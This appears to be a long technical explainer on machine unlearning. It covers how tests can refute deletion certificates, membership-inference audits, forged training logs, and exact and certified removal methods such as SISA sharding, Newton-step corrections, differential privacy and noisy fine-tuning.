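Tests can disprove an unlearning claim, but no number of passed tests can certify it. The (ε, δ) inequalities must hold for every set S of possible models. A test checks only one set, for example the models that complete a particular sentence with the volunteer's diagnosis, so a model may pass every test so far and fail the next. For instance, gradient ascent with a KL penalty looked successful on the Harry Potter novels, but no longer did after the model's weights were rounded.

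A test can be impossible to fail. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes a screen that ranks a model's losses on facts it was meant to forget against its losses on similar facts it never learned. With four facts of each kind, the facts to be forgotten can occupy 70 different sets of positions in the ranking, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung screened up to 20 models at a time, so they needed a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less to exclude a model. The screen therefore could not exclude any of their 820 unlearned models, however much they remembered. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the screen excluded 498 of the same models.

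### Refuting a claimed epsilon

One good detector is enough to disprove a certificate. Suppose the volunteer's lawyer has a detector that raises an alarm for 30% of unlearned models and 1% of reference models. If epsilon were 1 and delta 0.00001, it could catch at most 2.7% of unlearned models, so the claim is false. The smallest epsilon that fits these rates comes from

0.30 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + 0.00001,

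which makes e^ε at least about 30, and epsilon at least ln 30, or about 3.4.

The lawyer has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models. If the detector raises 300 alarms for 1,000 unlearned models and 10 for 1,000 reference models, standard 95% confidence intervals put the catch rate at at least 27.2% and the false-alarm rate at at most 1.83%. Epsilon is then at least ln(27.2/1.83), or about 2.7. With 100 models of each kind and the same observed rates, this lower bound falls to about 1.4.

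The calculation gives only a lower bound on epsilon. If a detector catches 1% of unlearned models and has a 1% false alarm rate, the bound is zero, which holds for any procedure. That result could mean either that the unlearning is perfect or that the detector is poor.

### Averages that hide exposed individuals

The usual detector is membership inference, guessing from a model whether a given example was in its training data. To test unlearning, the attacker guesses whether the model learned and then unlearned the example or never trained on it. Many studies apply one rule to all examples and report the average accuracy, where 50% is chance. The average can hide serious failures on a few examples. If an attacker is right half the time on 190 of 200 unlearned examples and always right on the other ten, the average is 52.5%.

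Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a separate rule for each example. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier. This gave them, for each photograph, 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They recorded log(p/(1 − p)) for each model, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, and fitted a bell curve to each group.

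Suppose the curves for one photograph are centred at 1 for models that unlearned it and −1 for models that never saw it (probabilities of 73% and 27%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack gives the photograph a probability of 73%, that result is e², or about 7.4, times as likely from a model that unlearned the photograph as from one that never saw it. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the attacker can be 88% sure that the model once learned it. A rule shared by all photographs would miss this, because many easy photographs get 73% from models that never saw them.

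Before unlearning, the attack with a shared rule and the attack with separate rules were both more than 78% accurate. The two best unlearning methods cut the shared-rule attack's accuracy to below 55%, but the attack with separate rules still exposed many of the forgotten photographs. Unlearning also made some photographs easier to identify, including ones that nobody had asked to remove. With two leading methods, more than half of the remaining training examples became more exposed.

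Stronger attacks have since found more leakage. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) targeted vulnerable examples instead of random ones and gave the attacker only the final model's answers. Against a method based on gradient ascent, with a 1% false alarm rate, the attack identified at least 20% of the targets on images and up to 54% on seven-token sequences from Wikipedia. By the calculation above, a certificate for that method would need an epsilon of at least 3.0 for the image result and 4.0 for the highest text result. In a separate measurement, Naderloui and colleagues found that most methods did not produce a model close to a retrained one.

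A correct test result can go out of date. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns that an example safe from membership inference today can become exposed when other people's data are removed. A provider who decided not to unlearn the volunteer's history because an attack failed might have to reverse that decision after the next volunteer withdraws. A certificate does not have this problem as long as later removals do not use the volunteer's history, because they are then post-processing.

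### The same weights from different data

An expert hired by the volunteer to inspect the weights might not be able to tell whether the model was trained on the volunteer's data, because different training data can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point this out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A training step depends only on the average of the changes computed from each example in a batch. For example, two histories that would change a weight by 1 and 3 produce the same step as two others that would each change it by 2, because the average is 2 in both cases.

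A provider could instead offer a training log, which lists the weights after every step and the batch that produced them. An auditor could recompute each step and check that no batch contains the volunteer's history. Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can forge such a log. The provider keeps the original weights, including whatever the model learned from the volunteer, and replaces each batch in the log that contained the history with one that produces nearly the same change in the weights. The forged steps can pass because auditors have to allow for small differences in results between computers.

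Forging may be harder to hide than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) constructs almost perfect forgeries for one-layer networks, but only by letting the forger invent data freely. Errors in earlier attacks were about 100,000 times larger. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove under certain smoothness conditions that the volume of data points that can imitate a given step to within a tolerance t shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the step. If d is 22 and r is 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes this bound ten billion times smaller. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle notice. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes cryptographic proofs of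 unlearning designed to resist two known forging attacks.

All of these defences examine how the provider trained the model, because the final weights are the same whether the log is honest or forged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined for an algorithm. This undermines definitions based on the distance between weights, but it fits certified unlearning, which already compares the distributions that two procedures produce. An honest retraining run draws its batches from the retain set by a fixed rule, while a forger needs the volunteer's history to pick batches that imitate it. However, someone still has to check that the provider ran the certified procedure, as Thudi and colleagues note.

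### What TOFU and MUSE compare

TOFU and MUSE both include retrained models, but not every score uses them. TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each forget-set question, it calculates each model's truth ratio, which compares the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the share of questions with truth ratios below each possible value and finds the largest gap between the two models.

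A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. When a model has to forget two authors, the test uses 40 questions, and the p-value drops below 0.05 only if the gap exceeds about 0.30. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the gap has to exceed only about 0.10. A method can therefore pass on a small forget set with a gap that would make it fail on a large one. Yoon and colleagues also point out that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count unlearning as successful if the model stops giving the original answer.

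MUSE's privacy score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, but its scores for verbatim text and for questions about the forgotten material do not. Lower is better on those two scores, so a model that outputs nonsense can beat the retrained model.

### Evidence from the provider

A volunteer who asks for deletion may also want some evidence that it happened. Tiwary and colleagues call this auditability, and it was one of the four criteria in their comparison of eleven heuristic methods:

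- **Forgetting and preserved ability.** They counted how many of the content words in the correct answer appeared in the model's answer, ignoring words already in the question. The share should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set.
- **Leakage.** An attacker sees only the model's written answers and looks for refusals or repetitive text. The attacker succeeds if these are more common for forgotten authors than for new invented authors that the model never learned about.
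- **Auditability.** The provider measures how much less likely each correct answer has become since unlearning. The score is the chance that a random forget-set answer has lost more probability than a random retain-set answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The next table gives the results for a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors.

| Methods | Auditable | Hides the deletion | Forgets | Preserves ability |
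|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, PDU, UNDIAL | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DPO | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient difference, RMU, WGA | yes | no | yes | no |
| SimNPO | yes | partly | partly | no |
| Gradient ascent, SatImp | no | partly | no | no |
| CEU | no | yes | no | no |

No method met all four criteria, because ten of the eleven damaged the model's answers about other authors, and the other, DPO, revealed the deletion by training the model to say it doesn't know. The results depend on the setting, though. With an 8-billion-parameter model and only two authors to forget, WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, scored at least 0.80 on every criterion.

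A high auditability score shows that the provider made the forget-set answers less likely, but the information may still be in the weights. NPO scored 0.999, yet fine-tuning on other authors' names can restore names that NPO suppressed.

If a method is not auditable, Tiwary and colleagues propose training the unlearned model further until each token of a forget-set answer is on average about 400 times less likely than under the original model. This training optimizes the quantity the audit measures, so a good audit score afterwards is not independent evidence.

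The other part changes how the system answers questions. The original model, which learned from the forget set, drafts every answer. If the draft is much less likely under the unlearned model, the system rejects it and has the original model try again without the rejected content words, up to three times. With the 8-billion-weight model and 20 authors to forget, this raised the average scores for preserved ability from 0.63 to 0.96 and for hiding the deletion from 0.75 to 0.99. On the MUSE news articles, preserved ability fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the system also rejected correct answers about retained articles.

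The remedy has a drawback as a way to honour a deletion request, because the provider keeps the original weights and uses them for every answer. The unlearned model serves only as a filter. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with either model's weights might be able to extract the deleted data, and they advise against using the method for models with public weights. They also concede that even retraining from scratch cannot show an outsider that the data was deleted.

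### Certification without a retrained model

A provider that can retrain a model for comparison has little need for unlearning, so a way to judge unlearned models without a retrained one would be useful. To study whether this is possible, Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small language models, with five random seeds each, and retrained a reference model for each of the 45 cases. Their first certificate set fixed limits on the damage to retained facts and on how far the model's other answers had shifted after it relearned the forgotten facts. The retrained reference met all the requirements in only one of the 45 cases.

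The screen for remaining knowledge worked much better. It rejected the model that had forgotten nothing in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. Yang and Yeung then tried to get a model that retained every fact past their tests by subtracting 10 from its raw output scores for the forget-set answers. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that used only its outputs, though relearning would have exposed it immediately.

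Yang and Yeung also prove a theorem about what a tester can know without a retrained model. The tester sees how well each unlearned model predicts the forget set, how that model behaves after relearning, and how well the original model predicts similar facts that it never learned. Under their assumptions, some rule can always pick an adequate model from this information if and only if the information determines how well a retrained model would predict the forget set.

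A retrained Delphi-2M might give the volunteer's heart disease a probability of 30% or of 0.1%, depending on other patients' histories. If the tester sees the same things in both situations, any rule must pick the same unlearned model in both. The assumptions imply that no model is adequate in both, so the rule is wrong in at least one.

TOFU shows this problem in practice. The retrained model can partly predict the forgotten answers from the style of the others, so its loss on them is only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on new questions. A screen that requires forgotten facts to look like new ones rejected all 16 unlearned models in every run. The theorem does not rule out certification by someone with more access, for example to the weights or the training process.

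### A bound on average behaviour

It is also possible to prove something weaker than a certificate. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, correct a classifier's outputs with two simple statistical models, called proxies. One proxy describes all the training data and the other only the retain set. The corrected probability of each label is proportional to

(original probability) × (retain-set proxy's probability / full-data proxy's probability)^η,

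where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, the full-data proxy gives them 60% and 40%, and the retain-set proxy gives 30% and 70%. With η at 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "cat" and 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 for "dog", so the corrected probability of "cat" is about 53%.

Dine and Furon prove that, for η up to a maximum they can calculate, the correction never increases the average KL divergence from the ideal classifier for the retained data. This ideal classifier gives the true label probabilities, which a retrained model would only approximate. The proof requires the retain-set proxy to describe the ideal at least as well as the full-data proxy does, and a provider can only partly test this condition.

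The guarantee is useful for a company that wants to improve its classifier's predictions overall by removing bad data. It offers much less to one volunteer among many, and Dine and Furon state that their bounds are not privacy guarantees for individual examples.

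## How are exact deletion and certified removal achieved in simple models?

Provable unlearning is easiest when the developer plans for it before training. The developer can confine each record's influence to one part of the model and later retrain only that part. If the model is simple enough, they can instead calculate how a deletion should change the weights and add random noise to mask the small error in the calculation. Or they can add enough noise during training that no single record has much effect on the model, so it doesn't need to change when someone withdraws their data.

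### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. SISA randomly splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates. To answer a query, the system takes a majority vote of the models' predictions or averages their predicted probabilities. When a volunteer withdraws, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained their record.

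Retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted record is exact unlearning. Suppose the provider assigned each record independently at random to one of 20 shards and trained one model on each shard. Removing the volunteer's record leaves the others distributed over the shards just as if the volunteer had never joined. Nineteen of the models never used the record, and the provider retrains the twentieth without it. The 20 models then have the same joint distribution as 20 models trained this way on the retain set. Because the two distributions are identical, the guarantee survives any post-processing. The argument assumes that the volunteer's decision to withdraw did not depend on the published models, a condition that Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) examine in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*.

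With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when the provider handles many deletions together. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 after one random deletion and 0.95^K after K deletions, so the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − 0.95^K.

| Random deletions handled together | Expected share of the 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
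| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 150 | 99.95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, or about 60 requests for the 20 shards here. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that changes to about 150 records are enough to affect all 20.

Sharding is more useful when each request must be handled promptly. Handling 50 requests one at a time takes 50 × 5%, or 2.5 full trainings. That is more than the 0.92 of a training needed for a single batch, but far less than retraining the whole model after each of the 50 requests.

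Slicing saves some more time. Each shard's model trains first on one slice of its data, then on two, and so on. The provider saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice, so if the deleted record was in slice 30 of 50, retraining can start from the copy saved before slice 30 was added. For a single random deletion, this makes retraining a shard at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the later stages use the most data and nearly every restart repeats them. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster.

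These settings produce 1,000 saved copies of the weights. The copies would take up about 9 gigabytes for a model the size of Delphi-2M, at 4 bytes per weight, and 16 terabytes for a language model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. The provider also has to keep the retain set and run every query through 20 models instead of one.

Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can reduce accuracy. The loss was less than two percentage points on the shopping records and house numbers, but it grew to more than five on simple tasks with more than 20 shards. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An ordinary model included the right category in its top five guesses 92.9% of the time. Sharding lowered this by an average of 16 points with majority voting and 12 with averaged probabilities. Retraining was only 1.36 times faster for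 39 requests.

Starting from a network already trained on public data recovers most of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, split a smaller photograph collection into ten shards, and lost less than one point on the same measure. However, the guarantee then covers only the smaller collection, and deleting an ImageNet photograph would still require retraining the original network.

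A provider who can predict which people are likely to request deletion can also group their records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with users from three countries, each with its own rate of deletion requests. The provider retrained on fewer records on average, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4% because the shards were unequal in size.

### Correcting the weights with one Newton step

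A provider doesn't need to retrain a model if it can calculate the weights that retraining would produce. This is possible for some models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl when plotted against the weights. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the bowl has a single lowest point, which training finds. Deleting a record changes the bowl slightly, so the provider has to find the new lowest point.

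In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), the provider does this with a Newton step:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w is the original list of weights, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient at w, and H is the Hessian, a table describing how sharply the retain-set loss curves in every direction. In a model with one weight, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature.

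We can test the Newton step on the mean of 1,000 survey responses, which is the value that minimizes half the sum of squared distances to them. In the earlier example, the mean was 0.5002 and the respondent who withdrew had contributed 0.9. The gradient of that respondent's term is 0.5002 − 0.9 = −0.3998, and the curvature of the other 999 terms is 999. The Newton step therefore gives 0.5002 − 0.3998/999, or 0.4998, which is the mean of the remaining responses. The step is exact for any squared-error loss because the curvature is the same everywhere, so the deletion is exact and needs no noise.

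In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss changes with the weights, so one Newton step slightly misses the new minimum. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and gives every patient the same probability of heart disease, 1/(1 + e^−w). If four of ten patients have the disease, training sets this probability to 40%. If one of the four withdraws, retraining would lower it to 3/9, or 33.3%, while one Newton step lowers it to 33.6%. The gradient of the retain-set loss would be zero after retraining, but is about 0.020 after the Newton step. If there were instead 1,000 patients, 400 of them with the disease, and one of the 400 withdrew, the gradient after the step would be about 0.00015.

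Guo and colleagues prove that the leftover gradient is never longer than

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of training examples, C is the largest gradient any one example can have, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

As with the two survey means published without noise, even a tiny difference can reveal the deletion. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data, so a value of 0.000001 shows that the record was there. The Newton step alone therefore does not certify removal, as *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also stresses.

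### How noise hides the remaining error

To hide the error, Guo and colleagues add a random term, b·w, to the loss during the original training. Here b is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and b·w is the sum of each weight times its random number. This tilts the loss in a random direction, so training ends at slightly different weights each time.

Suppose an expert receives the final weights after a deletion and calculates g, the gradient of the retain-set loss without the tilt. If the provider retrained the model, the tilt exactly cancels this gradient, so b was −g. If the provider used a Newton step that left a gradient u, then b was u − g. The expert does not know b, and the two values differ only by u. If b came from a bell curve much wider than u, both values are almost equally likely, so the expert can learn little from the weights about which procedure the provider used.

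More precisely, if the leftover gradient is never longer than r, the procedure achieves (ε, δ) certified unlearning when each number in b has a standard deviation of

σ = cr/ε, with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2).

For a delta of 0.0001, c is about 4.4. In the example with ten patients, a proven limit of r = 0.02 and an epsilon of 1 require a σ of about 0.09, which typically moves the predicted probability by about one percentage point. With 1,000 patients and a limit of 0.0002, the probability typically moves by about 0.0001 percentage points. Because the noise masks the difference between the two procedures, this guarantee also holds after any post-processing.

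The errors from successive deletions can add up. The provider therefore sums the upper bounds on the leftover gradient from each deletion and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds σε/c. A larger σ allows more deletions before retraining but makes the model less accurate. Deleting unusual records uses up this allowance fastest. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections.

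The savings in time were large:

| Task | One removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Types of scene in photographs | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |

For the scenes and reviews, a network trained on public data first turned each input into a list of features, and only a linear model on top learned from the removable data. With an epsilon of 1, the scene model could handle the removal of more than 10,000 of its about one million photographs before retraining. Supporting this many removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

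One Newton step is less effective when a model has about as many weights as training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) analyses the case in which both numbers grow in proportion. For a single deletion, the noise needed after one step shrinks like 1/√n, and after two steps like 1/n. With n = 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The noise needed after one step was large enough to damage parts of the model unrelated to the deleted record.

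### Why the calculation fails for deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many local minima, so a model retrained without one record may end up in a different minimum from the original. The Newton step stays near the original weights, so it can reach a point where the gradient is almost zero but the weights are far from any that retraining would produce. A small gradient therefore no longer proves that the updated and retrained models are close.

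The step may also fail in a deep network, because the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. The calculation may then have no answer or may move the weights towards a higher loss. The method assumes that the original model was at the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. They also do not normally have usable values for the constants in the bound.

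Model size is another obstacle. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for Delphi-2M it would have about 4.8 trillion entries and take up 19 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Guo and colleagues listed models with non-convex losses as unsupported, and Warnecke and colleagues certified their corrections only for strongly convex losses, so certifying a neural network takes different methods.

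### Taking a few gradient steps instead

Ordinary gradient descent can remove data without computing the Hessian. In *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), the provider starts from the current weights, takes a few training steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the result. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, each step shrinks the distance to the minimum of the retain-set loss by at least a fixed factor. The noise masks the remaining distance, and the resulting guarantee still holds after any later processing of the published model that doesn't use the deleted data.

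The error stays bounded over repeated deletions, whereas it keeps growing with repeated Newton steps. Suppose each deletion moves the lowest point by at most 1 unit, and the training steps after each deletion cut the model's distance from that point to a tenth. The distance is at most 0.1 after the first deletion, (0.1 + 1)/10 = 0.11 after the second, and 0.111 after the third. It never exceeds one ninth, so the provider can use the same number of steps and the same amount of noise for every deletion.

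However, each gradient step uses the whole retain set, whereas most of the work for a Newton step can be done in advance. Gradient descent also takes only modestly fewer steps than retraining. For strongly convex losses, Neel and colleagues find that retraining to the same accuracy takes about log(εn/√d) more steps, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of weights. With ε = 1, a million examples and 100 weights, that is about 12 extra steps, up to a constant factor.

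In the simplest version, the provider keeps the noise-free weights private and starts the next deletion from them. The guarantee covers only the published weights. Neel and colleagues also give a version that saves only the noisy weights, but it needs more steps to recover from the noise.

### Training that needs no later deletion

Differential privacy achieves certified removal during the original training. Training is (ε, δ) differentially private if the two inequalities from the definition of certified unlearning hold for any two datasets that differ in one record. Developers commonly achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. The full training data and the same data without the volunteer's record are two such datasets, so the released model already satisfies the certificate for the volunteer's deletion and the provider can leave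 it unchanged.

Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy counts as forgetting. Guo and colleagues argue that if a model never memorizes its training data, there is no need to remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy limits each record's influence without eliminating it, and that eliminating it for every record would prevent the model from learning anything. Differential privacy meets the standard for certified unlearning but not the one for exact unlearning.

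The guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. Let P₀ be the probability that a model trained on all the data is in some set S, P₁ the same probability without one of the records, and P₂ without two. Applying the definition twice gives

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After k deletions, epsilon has become kε and delta has become

(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ.

The bracket contains k terms, none larger than e^(kε), so delta is at most k × e^(kε) × δ. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) obtains the same epsilon and sum for certain unlearning methods that handle k requests in succession.

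The table starts from an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001 for one record, and uses the exact sum for delta. The last column applies the limit that the definition of certified unlearning places on detectors.

| Records deleted | Epsilon | Delta | Highest catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00016 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.00061 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.014 | 99.3% |
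| 100 | 10 | above 1 | no limit |

To keep epsilon at 0.1 after ten deletions, the developer must train with an epsilon of 0.01, which takes roughly ten times as much noise. Guo and colleagues tested private training on the photographs of house numbers, with enough noise to support ten removals. At a total epsilon of about 0.1, the private network identified only 22.7% of the digits correctly. They reached 71.2% by using a private network only to extract features, then training a linear model on those features and removing records from it with Newton steps. The noise masks both the removed records' influence on the features and the small error left by the Newton steps, so the certificate applies to the whole system.

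### How many records can a model forget?

Differential privacy has to hide every record because nobody knows in advance who will withdraw. Unlearning begins once the records to remove are known, so it can first correct the weights and then add only enough noise to cover the remaining error. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya et al., 2021) measures this advantage by deletion capacity, the largest number of records a provider can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

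A rough calculation explains their result. Deleting m of n records can move the lowest point of a strongly convex loss by a distance proportional to m/n. Private training needs about that much noise in each of the d weights. The total length of independent noise in d weights is about √d times the noise in one, so its effect is proportional to √d × m/n. Keeping this below a fixed limit allows about n/√d deletions.

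When a Newton step is used to delete m of n records, the remaining error is proportional only to (m/n)², and so is the noise added to each weight. Across d weights, the total effect of the noise is proportional to √d × (m/n)², which allows about n/d^(1/4) deletions. For a million records and 10,000 weights, this is 100,000 deletions, compared with 10,000 for differential privacy, ignoring constants and the dependence on epsilon and delta. Sekhari and colleagues prove the n/d^(1/4) result for convex losses whose slope and change in curvature are both bounded.

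Huang and Canonne later proved that n/√d is the best possible dependence on n and d for methods that store nothing about the training data except the model. When a deletion request arrives, the method of Sekhari and colleagues needs the Hessian from the original training but not the retain set. This fits the conclusion of *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a model may have to retain extra information about its training data to handle arbitrary deletions. Huang and Canonne warn that such stored information can leak, and a certificate for the published weights does not cover it.

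The dependence on the number of weights can be avoided. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that a method based on gradient descent can delete a number of records proportional to n, however many weights the model has. Neel and colleagues' results suggest why. In their method, the loss caused by noise is proportional to the number of weights but shrinks exponentially with the number of gradient steps, so a few more steps can make up for many more weights.

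No method can delete an unlimited share of the data without harming the model, because the remaining records may no longer represent the population. Suppose a survey has 500 ones and 500 zeros, and 200 of the people who answered "one" withdraw. The mean of the remaining 800 responses is 0.375, although the population mean may still be 0.5. Retraining from scratch would also give 0.375, which is why the limit on deletion capacity that Sekhari and colleagues find applies even to methods with access to the whole retain set.

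## How can a neural network be certified?

A provider can certify a neural network by training it further on the retain set while adding enough noise to hide which weights it started from. The original and retrained models may begin far apart, but after enough noisy steps they lead to almost the same distribution of results. Koloskova and colleagues published this method, noisy fine-tuning, in June 2025. It needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss, and the survey *SoK* (2026) describes it as the typical way to certify models with non-convex losses. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, because the total noise grows with the size of the network.

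### Earlier methods that rely on smoothness

Earlier certificates for neural networks needed a known smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. With this constant, a provider can bound the distance between two training runs and add enough noise to mask it. Langevin unlearning adds noise during the original training, then continues the noisy training on the retain set after a deletion. Rewind-to-Delete returns to weights saved late in training, continues training on the retain set, and adds noise once at the end.

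On a non-convex loss, the bound on the distance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can increase the distance by 10%, 100 steps can multiply it by nearly 14,000, and the noise has to grow with it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore limited training to 40 passes through the data when they tested Rewind-to-Delete, whose proof also requires every step to use the whole dataset. Under these restrictions, their network classified about 4% of the photographs in CIFAR-100 correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 categories and about 55% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

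The Newton step can fail on deep networks if the loss is flat or curves downwards in some direction. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues adapt the step by adding a constant to the curvature in every direction. For example, adding 10 changes a curvature of −2 to 8, so the calculation works again. They then bound the remaining distance to the retrained model and add noise in proportion to that bound. In tests on three networks, their method's scores on the forget set were usually the closest to the retrained model's.

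Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, show that this bound becomes very loose when deletion requests are not a random sample, for example when most come from one country. The method with a single Newton step then adds far too much noise. They replace that step with several steps of limited length, so they need a smoothness constant only for the region around each step. In practice, they suggest estimating that constant numerically, but an estimate can be too low.

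A certificate means little if the model does not meet the assumptions of the proof. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited another Hessian-based method, whose guarantee is proved only for convex losses, on their CIFAR-100 network. They found that its epsilon was at least 142.5, a higher bound than they found for any heuristic method.

### The procedure

Noisy fine-tuning has five stages:

1. Clip the trained model. Treat its weights as one long vector, and if the vector is longer than a chosen limit C₀, shrink every weight in proportion until the length is C₀.
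2. Compute the gradient on a batch from the retain set, shrink it in the same way to a length of at most C₁, and take a training step.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 for the number of steps that the proof requires.
5. Fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise.

The last stage uses only the noisy model and the retain set, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the guarantee, no matter how long the stage runs. The provider can therefore use it to recover as much accuracy as compute allows.

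The procedure resembles differentially private training, which uses noise to hide each training record. Here the noise hides the starting weights instead. The retained records need no protection because they are also used by the reference model, which is a retrained model that has been through the same five stages.

The certificate also doesn't depend on the size of the forget set, because clipping limits the distance between any two starting models, whether their training data differ by one volunteer's history or by a tenth of the records. Under differential privacy, by contrast, epsilon grows with each withdrawn record.

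### How the noise closes the gap

Suppose we run the procedure twice with the same retain-set batches, once from the original model and once from the retrained one. Clipping limits the length of each weight vector to C₀, so the two are at most 2C₀ apart. Each gradient step can increase this distance by at most 2ηC₁, where η is the learning rate, because each gradient is clipped to a length of at most C₁. Both limits hold for any loss.

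Each round of noise can hide a small part of this gap. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in one run and 0.34 in the other, and both receive noise with a standard deviation of 1.96. A result of 1.20 is only about 1% more likely in the second run than in the first. If the noise in the first run is larger by 0.04, the two weights become equal, and an observer could hardly tell that difference in noise from ordinary chance.

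Hiding a distance a in this way adds αa²/(2σ²) to the Rényi divergence of order α, the measure of difference between distributions that Koloskova and colleagues use. Because this amount grows with the square of the distance, hiding the distance in many small parts increases the divergence less. In units of α/(2σ²), hiding a distance of 2 all at once adds 2² = 4, but hiding it in 100 parts of 0.02 adds 100 × 0.02² = 0.04.

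The gradients keep widening the gap in the meantime, however. Over T steps, the noise has to hide a total distance of 2C₀ + 2ηC₁T. Dividing this equally among the steps gives a Rényi divergence of at most

r = 2α(C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (Tσ²).

With too few steps, each round of noise has to hide a large part of the original gap. With too many, the gradients add more distance than the extra rounds can cheaply hide. The noise per step is smallest when T = C₀/(ηC₁), and is then

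σ² = 8αηC₀C₁/r.

This version leaves out weight decay, an optional term that pulls all the weights towards zero at each step.

### A worked example

Let both clipping limits be 1, the learning rate 0.01, epsilon 1 and delta 0.00001. The best number of steps is 1/(0.01 × 1) = 100. To find the noise, we need values of α and r that satisfy

r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) = 1,

which is the standard conversion from Rényi divergence to epsilon. The noise is smallest when α is about 24.5 and r is about 0.51. Then σ² is 8 × 24.5 × 0.01/0.51, or about 3.84, so σ is about 1.96.

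Noise of about 2 per weight is very large for a model whose weight vector has a length of at most 1. The length of a noise vector is roughly σ times the square root of the number of weights, so for a network with 20,000 weights it is 1.96 × 141, or about 280. Each step therefore adds noise about 280 times the maximum length of the clipped weight vector, while the training update moves the weights by at most 0.01.

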